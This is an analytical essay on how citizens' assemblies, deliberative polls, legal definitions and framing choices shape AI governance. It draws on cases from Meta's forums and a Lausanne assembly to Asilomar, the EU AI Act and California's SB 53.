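In October 2023 Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team held deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Meta chose the countries. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels, and a third were interested in taking part. 1,545 people deliberated, and a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys.

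An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Participants talked by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed silent and stepped in when someone was rude. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

The table shows the change in participants' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

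| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| They should use them if the user knows and can delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| They should be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Informed users may use them in any way, including for romance | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |
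| They should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

Most opinions barely moved. Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, 36 in each country, and found 30 significant changes, where chance alone would produce about seven. The most consistent result concerned the use of past conversations. Participants already preferred a policy that lets users know about this use and delete their history over one that allows secret use, and the weekend widened that gap. A good briefing should help people distinguish more clearly between similar proposals like these.

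The German results are less convincing. German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event. Five of Germany's eight significant changes were on those proposals, and they narrowed the initial difference in three cases and reversed it in two. Some of that would probably have happened without any discussion, because groups that differ partly by chance tend to look more alike when measured again. The Brazilian result on secret use is stronger, because participants began less favourable than the controls and moved further from them.

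The control group has another weakness. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to new arguments than people who only complete a survey.

The share of participants who knew what kind of data large language models learn from rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the country. Even in the best-informed country, only 41% answered correctly afterwards.

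Participants also became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by about four points in Brazil and five in Germany. These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points over the same period, so some people may have become more favourable to AI because they had tried it.

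### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A Swiss assembly in November 2025 gave its members more control over the agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes four days of meetings at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 volunteered, and a weighted draw selected 40 members.

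The first day was meant to create a "shared framework for deliberation". Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss work on open models. Two members of parliament, from the Centre and Green parties, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty with the participants. There was no politician from the Swiss People's Party, the country's largest. On the second day, participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, which campaigns on technology policy. They then sorted their concerns into eight groups, which they reduced to five on the third day. On the fourth day they wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for work made by humans.

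The assembly gave loss of control less prominence than the survey might suggest. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses. When respondents chose priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, and preventing unemployment received 9%. Yet the assembly's five issues included work but not uncontrollable AI. In its preamble, the assembly did call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but its 20 proposals include no way to impose them.

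Salathé's introduction may be part of the reason, since the EPFL AI Center does not list loss of control among its subjects. Participants may also have reasonably thought that a Swiss federal office could do more about retraining than about superintelligence.

Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and, on average, had a more favourable view of AI by the end, though there was no control group. In one proposal, they asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build, among the examples. They may have wanted to support an institution they trusted, without any push from the organisers. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies. But people who trust their host are less likely to notice its influence.

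### Newer polls, and the missing catastrophe

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two more polls in late 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one on Colorado's AI Act, which regulated algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*), so even a well-designed poll can be out of date within months.

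The other poll, summarised in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses if the user had to approve an action first. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value. Neither question covered whether companies should build agents at all, so a participant who thought they shouldn't would have had to object to the questions.

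All these events dealt mainly with everyday uses of AI or its effects on society. Earlier panels were also broad. The People's Panel on AI gathered eleven people in London during the 2023 Bletchley summit, and Belgium brought together sixty people in 2024 to discuss the EU's approach to AI.

Project Save the World, a group concerned with global threats, held an "AI Risk Inquiry" in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the participants were members who had signed up for five weekly discussions. They had chosen the subject, much like the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a global assembly chosen by lot, with carefully vetted information. So far there is little evidence of how a random sample would judge the risk of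 extinction after hearing both sides.

### Proposals for a global assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore of Yale University objects that experts leave the public out of their accounts of AI. In her view, the scenario "AI 2027" treats people as a population that elites must protect. Landemore (2023) had already called for a global, deliberative approach to AI, and *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, her essay of August 2026, sets out a plan in three stages:

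1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it.
2. People from around the world would discuss the resulting draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

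The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that companies do not control the process.

The first stage is fast, but people have little to base their views on because they haven't yet discussed the issue with each other. Landemore concedes that chatbots are not neutral. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* that found some models express more secular or individualist values than any society in the World Values Survey. A system with such values could distort the draft when it summarises what people want. The later stages are supposed to correct this, if there is time to hold them.

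In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, apply the idea to the narrower question of how fast frontier AI should develop. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said they wanted to slow down, but each company and country fears that its rivals won't. Landemore and Tang call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although each could catch a hare alone.

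Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. Slowing down is the better bet if the company is more than 60% sure that every rival will do the same. If it has four rivals and is 90% sure of each independently, the chance that they all slow down is about 66%, so it should slow down too. With a fifth rival the chance falls to 59%, and it should race. A little more trust in each rival could make slowing down the better bet again, without any threat of punishment.

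Landemore and Tang conclude that AI companies and governments need verification and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators can inspect a company's systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who were brought in by the company and judge by its thresholds. A citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments is supposed to be more credible.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down is worth 12, the problem is a prisoner's dilemma, and a company does better by racing however much it trusts its rivals. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may value a lead in AI that highly. It is also unclear how much an assembly would add to the verification, because its members would have to rely on the same evaluators. And the companies could not know in advance that the assembly would favour a slowdown, unless the organisers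 had chosen the question or the briefing to ensure that result.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that general support for deliberative democracy does not settle which questions suit an assembly. An assembly is well suited to judging how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, which is a question of value, but not to judging whether an evaluator can detect a secret training run.

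### Taiwan and the Citizens' Track

Tang argues for public deliberation largely from Taiwan's experience. From 2015 the vTaiwan project used Pol.is, software that lets people post short statements and vote on one another's, but not reply. The software groups people by their votes and shows which statements have support across the groups. In a dispute over Uber, officials took such statements into a meeting with the company and taxi drivers, and later rules required insurance and licensed drivers. Participants write the shared frame themselves, but Pol.is shows only what they already think.

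Rose reports Tang's claim that these innovations, along with changes in values and communication, raised trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Other events could explain much of the increase. In 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. By 2020 a different party was in power, and its government had contained the first wave of Covid-19 better than almost any other. Taiwan has also held a deliberative poll on AI and the integrity of information, listed in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*.

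The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make such deliberation a regular part of international meetings, including the UN's Global Dialogue. According to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, the campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next dialogue at the end of that month. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The toolkit may matter more than the recommendations, because whoever designs it will in effect write a first draft of the frame for every community that uses it.

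A June 2026 report advising the Scottish and UK governments also favours an assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026).

### Whether the briefing decides the answer

Critics suspect that whoever writes the briefing decides the result, and the published AI cases partly support this. Participants came to view AI more favourably in Lausanne and at Meta's events in four countries. Support for AI also rose as participants learned more in a deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on using AI in the public sector, for example to place refugees or decide on parole (listed in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). A company, a university's AI centre and academic researchers organised these events. At Harvard, where the speaker had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience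 became more worried.

Defenders can reply that people may have good reasons to like a useful technology more after learning about it. Meta's participants also turned against some practices that might benefit a company, such as the secret use of past conversations. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. A briefing written purely as publicity would be unlikely to have those effects.

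Vetting by opponents helps most when the opponents can also change the list of options, as Frazier's proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) shows. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies seeking certain federal contracts would have to adopt one. Members would first receive three months of training, using materials that experts in government and industry had compiled. This would leave them far better briefed than most citizens ever are, but heavily dependent on the people they were supposed to check.

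Organisers could test the effect of the briefing directly and fairly cheaply. They could split a random sample in two and have one half briefed by people who fear catastrophe and the other by people who don't. Both halves would then question the same experts. If they reached similar conclusions, that would suggest the briefing matters less than critics think. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI.

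### People who were not in the room

Informing a few hundred people leaves the rest of the country as uninformed as before. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of lasting effects on participants and of effects on people who did not take part, and found the evidence for most of these effects tentative. Rose is therefore too confident in writing that decades of research show wider effects, including more trust in institutions.

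The best evidence on how deliberation affects people who did not attend comes from Oregon. In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly chosen voters spent five days on a ballot measure that would lengthen prison sentences for certain repeat offenders. They wrote a page of findings and arguments for and against the measure, which the state printed in the official pamphlet sent to every voter. Twenty-one of the 24 opposed the measure. In a later survey experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, people who had read the page knew more about the measure and were much less likely to support it.

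The page is a good example of a shared frame because citizens wrote it for other citizens before a vote and included both sides. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, because many people never read the page. Readers may also have copied the panel's verdict without following its reasons. There appears to be no comparable experiment on an AI assembly, although one would need only a short summary of the Lausanne proposals and an ordinary survey sample.

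The alternative is to let far more people take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin's proposal for a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. Human moderators would make that very expensive. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, therefore studies whether groups with an automated moderator can produce similar benefits. If they can, moderation will no longer be the main limit on size, but organisers will still have to persuade people who dislike politics to turn up.

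### When sponsors ignore the result

Landemore complains that companies have asked the public for advice and then done little with it. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of collecting public input, and she says nothing came of it on the scale OpenAI could support. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and its answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. But in January 2026 a small internal team wrote Anthropic's new constitution, with input from a few outside experts and the model.

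*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the 2023 experiment more strongly. The public's principles affected only part of one stage of training, so participants had to accept every other decision about the model. Some of the principles also had very little substance, such as "AI should be more convenient", which suggests that people needed more information and time.

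Governments ignore assemblies too. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by randomly selected citizens, claims that more than 60% of the convention's 149 proposals are now policy, but that figure depends heavily on whether weakened versions count. In 2021 the convention's own members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

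Lukensmeyer (2026), writing in *Daedalus*, argues that trust begins to return when citizens see their contributions influence decisions. She still regards national assemblies in the United States as an aspiration and expects more from states and cities. A sponsor unwilling to commit to following an assembly's recommendations could at least promise beforehand to answer each one publicly by a fixed date. Oregon's panel did not depend on such a promise, because the state sent the panel's findings directly to the voters who would decide.

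## How a frame can favour some policies before they are debated

Sponsors can ignore a recommendation they dislike, but they may never receive one if they choose how people describe the problem. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that the definition of the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Three decades later, Entman described how framing can suggest a remedy.

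Suppose a chatbot encourages a lonely fifteen-year-old to hurt himself, and a legislature decides to hold a hearing. The clerk has to title the hearing before inviting anyone.

| Title of the hearing | Cause it suggests | Witnesses | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of AI safety | Training did not make the model behave | AI engineers | Tests before release |
| Defective consumer products | The company sold something it should have known was harmful | Lawyers, company executives | Liability |
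| Teenage mental health | Loneliness, and too few people to talk to | Psychologists, teachers | Age limits, money for school counsellors |

All three titles are accurate, and the clerk may have no view about policy. But engineers know about tests, so they will probably propose them, and a member who wants more counsellors will first have to explain what counsellors have to do with AI safety. The title affects who has to do this extra arguing, but it does not settle the outcome, because any witness can challenge it.

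### What the biologists left out at Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared this could create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with this recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

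At the start of the meeting, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, which left laboratory safety as the subject. The participants sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each class with precautions. These included physical precautions, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on this scheme.

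Berg later defended the narrow agenda. He wrote that the meeting was short and that uses such as altering human genes were still speculative. The participants struggled to agree even about laboratories, and four days on the ethics of human genetics would probably have produced no rules. New evidence could also change people's minds about containment. When experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than many had feared, the NIH began to relax its guidelines.

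Critics object that the agenda made molecular biologists the experts, put their main funder in charge of regulation, and made laboratory rules the remedy. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private.

The public had a say in at least one city. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work while a panel of residents studied it. Early in 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with stricter precautions than the NIH required. This suggests that the organisers at Asilomar had little to fear from the public. But the city had asked the panel only whether the research might endanger public health, so even these residents worked within the scientists' frame.

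The Asilomar conference of February 1975 left out weapons, which looked reasonable because a treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect. However, the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to the conference, was already building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Laboratory rules could not have stopped that programme, but a discussion of misuse might at least have drawn attention to the treaty's lack of inspections.

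The narrow agenda was sensible for a four-day meeting, but the organisers should have set a later date or another forum for the questions they left out. One meeting can omit a subject with little harm if another soon takes it up, which also answers Hibbard's complaint that the 2006 Singularity Summit had no advocate of regulation.

### From a term to a legal duty

A legal definition can outlast people's memory of how a meeting was framed, because it stays in force until somebody amends it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to many of the same companies but use different terms for the danger.

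| | "Systemic risk" in the EU | "Catastrophic risk" in California |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of their reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale | A foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident |
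| Events covered | No closed list | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
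| A harm outside the definition | A specialised program misreads thousands of hospital scans | A chatbot encourages sixty people to kill themselves in separate conversations over a year |

Under the EU's AI Act, Omar's hospital program can never pose a systemic risk, however many patients it harms, because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act covers medical software separately, under its rules for "high-risk" systems. The sixty suicides fall outside SB 53 because no single incident kills more than fifty people and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list of events. They could count as a systemic risk in the EU because they concern public health and the same model could affect people across the continent.

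In the same session, California's legislators addressed such deaths by passing SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. So a legislature that uses a narrow term can still act on other harms, although supporters have to campaign for a second law.

The two laws also differ less in practice than in wording. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and they will naturally test for the events the law lists. The European definition is much broader, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks for them to assess in every case: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Three of the four resemble items on California's list. A broad legal term therefore leaves much of the framing to whoever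 writes the guidance, usually under less public scrutiny.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

The best-known complaint about framing in the AI debate is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords made a similar point about distracting policymakers. The paper adds that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a commentary for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh objected that the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier models helped determine who got attention, and consequently power. Before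 these disputes, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence were easy to tell but might not describe the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated each kind of outcome.

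The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change compared with people who read no headlines. The figure in brackets is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

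| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi did not get that result again when they repeated the test with more people. A rough calculation from their figures gives the repeated result a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in all four groups of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

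The experiments are large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. But participants read five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. Somebody can be more worried about extinction and just as worried about biased software, whereas a minister organising one summit has to decide which gets more time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, accepting that the results count against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets and agendas from before and after talk of extinction became common. So far the critics have shown that the Bletchley summit gave more time to future dangers, but not that present harms would otherwise have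 received that time.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that the public should hear less about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) presents a message test and a campaign strategy, with much better evidence for the test than for the strategy.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they could not rate everything as important. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

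The abstract slightly overstates the results. It places existential risk last "across all demographics", but the theme ranked second-worst for some groups and fourth of six for people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero. A different message about extinction might also have scored better. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether even the top-ranked message would get anyone to sign a petition.

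The strategy is to mobilise people over jobs, children and relationships, then use that pressure to secure audits, safety tests before release and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They did not test whether the pressure would lead to such rules, and they admit that campaigns might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. They also had not tested their psychological explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, on messages about AI.

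A campaign of this kind chooses the description of the problem that it expects will lead to the policy it wants, and critics suspect that every frame is chosen this way. This need not be dishonest, because parents and people who fear extinction can both have good reasons to want independent audits. Campaigners would mislead parents only if they hid their aim of reducing extinction risk, or if they supported rules that did little for children.

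### Races, wars and other metaphors

In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at Cambridge, Stone (2024) studied metaphors that speakers may not choose deliberately. He examined about 300,000 words from political leaders, legislators, officials, companies, academics, advocates and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of the material came from committee meetings, and social media comments represented the public.

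Stone found that companies consistently described AI development as a race. Officials described it as a journey with steps and milestones. Advocates and academics often used war metaphors, along with many others.

When AI development is framed as a race, people assume that everyone wants the prize and that rules exist to stop cheating, so they rarely ask whether to race at all. Stone thinks that a legislator who hears an official and a company executive on the same panel may believe they agree, although only the executive has defined the finish line. Framing it as a war has a different weakness, because a war needs an enemy. Few people consider technology executives evil enough to be that enemy, so the public settles on a foreign state. The public then wants its own country's companies to win, and advocates who used the war frame to restrain the industry have helped it instead.

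Stone's explanation of how a frame can work against the people who use it is ingenious, but he gives no counts of the metaphors in the talk and did not test how the public reasons. He bases his claim about the power of metaphor partly on an experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime figures. Those who read crime described as a beast tended to want more policing, while those who read it described as a virus tended to want social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues later ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor, though the original researchers have since reported new results that support one.

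Framing effects also tend to weaken when people hear both sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who encountered opposing frames on an issue mostly relied on their own values. Organisers of a hearing on AI could therefore do more good by having a second witness describe the problem in different terms than by searching for neutral terms.

### "AI accidents"

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), Lee Sharkey proposed that people worried about AI use the term "AI risk" more sparingly. The term can mean any danger from AI, but people worried about superintelligence often used it to mean only a catastrophic accident. Sceptics who said they were not concerned about "AI risk" therefore seemed to disagree with them about everything, even if they wanted safer cars and fairer courts.

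Sharkey suggested talking about "AI accidents" where that was what people meant. He took his definition from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where an accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. The term would cover a crash by a self-driving car, racist software in a court, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. Sceptics and worriers could then use the same scale and disagree about how severe real accidents might be. Sharkey expected the term to make large accidents easier to raise in a government office, where a junior official might not dare to mention human extinction. He also pointed out that engineers try to prevent car accidents and do not talk about "car risk".

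Several comments on the Effective Altruism Forum identified what the proposed new term would leave out. One commenter objected that "accident" suggests a departure from normal behaviour, whereas the fear is that an advanced system could cause disaster by doing exactly what its designers specified. Another thought that university computing departments would relabel their research as AI safety to attract money, as chemists once did with nanotechnology. A third warned that people would agree to prevent accidents and then find they had apparently endorsed a particular theory about superintelligence, the same kind of false agreement that misled Ruth and Omar. Someone also suggested testing the two terms in a survey of AI researchers, but nobody seems to have done this.

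Describing the problem as accidents also makes engineers the obvious experts and better design the obvious remedy. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* points out that some dangers are neither accidents nor deliberate misuse, such as AI that unsettles nuclear deterrence. A general who fears that new sensors could locate his country's submarines may put his missiles on higher alert, even though every system works as intended and nobody has attacked. A treaty might help in that case, but better software would not. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* goes further and calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

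Policy researchers did come to use the phrase. In their CSET brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned about failures in hospitals, power plants and weapons. Nothing suggests they got the term from Sharkey, and it has not replaced "AI risk".

### Where the terms come from

Sharkey thought a change of terms was feasible because the AI safety community was small and cohesive. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, think outsiders should examine this cohesion. They describe overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk that have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied this in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

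Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and takes a job building language models. She realises that the community that influenced these choices is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and officials. This influence does not require a conspiracy. A prize for the best essay on when machines will overtake people, for example, gives every entrant a financial reason to treat that question as important. They also emphasise the role of money, including grants from the FTX foundation before the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

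Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote this description of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. They recognise that researchers often define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, but argue that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Their reason is practical: the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and which of them politicians consult. Under their definition, Ruth and Omar would both be right to call their concerns "AI safety", though the committee would still have to divide the money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this frame also has limits, since questions about power and legitimacy are hard to express in terms of reducing harm.

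Another response to the risk that a close community becomes an intellectual monoculture is to make its claims easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly and disclose attempts to find faults in their systems. This would help outsiders who want to check a result more than it would help people who think the community is studying the wrong problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual community outside universities, these researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

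It is less clear how much influence the AI safety community has. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the community's culture with driving much current research and policymaking. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took the Senate roadmap's section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of political relevance, even though the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation. Less than a year later, the Paris summit took place and governments began to remove "safety" from the names of their institutes. The community would probably have prevented this if it could dictate the terms of debate. Ahmed and colleagues convincingly explain how ideas spread among people who are already interested, but the community's influence on governments seems to depend on who is in office.

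Other groups also try to set the initial terms of debate. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes AI researchers and employees in general as an epistemic community with access to leaders that has tried to influence those terms, including on military AI. The sensible response to one organised group is usually to help others organise and invite them to the same meetings.

### Too late for definitions, or too early for laws

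One objection is that careful discussion of terms can itself favour doing nothing. While people discuss, companies release products and users come to depend on them, and anyone who benefits from the delay can ask for another round of definitions. US controls on acid rain were delayed in a similar way. Congress set up a ten-year research programme in 1980, and for most of the decade the Reagan administration resisted new controls, saying the science was uncertain. Congress passed them in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment.

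Legislators have often regulated AI without waiting for agreement on terms. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Anyone who now proposes agreeing on terms before policy is addressing people who are already bound by the terms in these laws.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. A law based on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 would probably have focused on robots that learn by trial and error, with few provisions for chatbots. Lawmakers today can draw on years of evidence about chatbots, but a law would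 now be harder to pass because it would affect some of the richest companies in the world and hundreds of millions of users.

Collingridge's dilemma supports arguments both for discussing terms early and for waiting. Early discussion is easier because few people have a stake in the terms, but the participants are guessing about how the technology will develop. Collingridge advised making decisions that people can easily correct later. As a rough test, this advice favours waiting when a term would be hard to change once adopted.

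Suppose a rule would prevent $2 million of harm a month, and legislators could spend six months discussing its definitions before passing it. The delay would allow $12 million of harm, but the discussion would lower the chance of a bad definition from 40% to 15%. If a bad definition would do $60 million of damage before anyone could amend it, the discussion would save an expected $15 million, which justifies the delay. If legislators could amend the law quickly enough to limit the damage to $20 million, the discussion would save only an expected $5 million, and they should pass the rule first.

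Legislators seldom have such figures, but they can make their terms easier to correct, as they did with the AI Act's adjustable computing threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes, although the legislature must still vote on them. Relaxing strict rules is also easier than extending narrow ones. The biologists at Asilomar began with strict rules, and few scientists objected when the NIH relaxed them. A legislature that tries to widen a narrow definition of AI risk will meet opposition from companies that the old definition left out.
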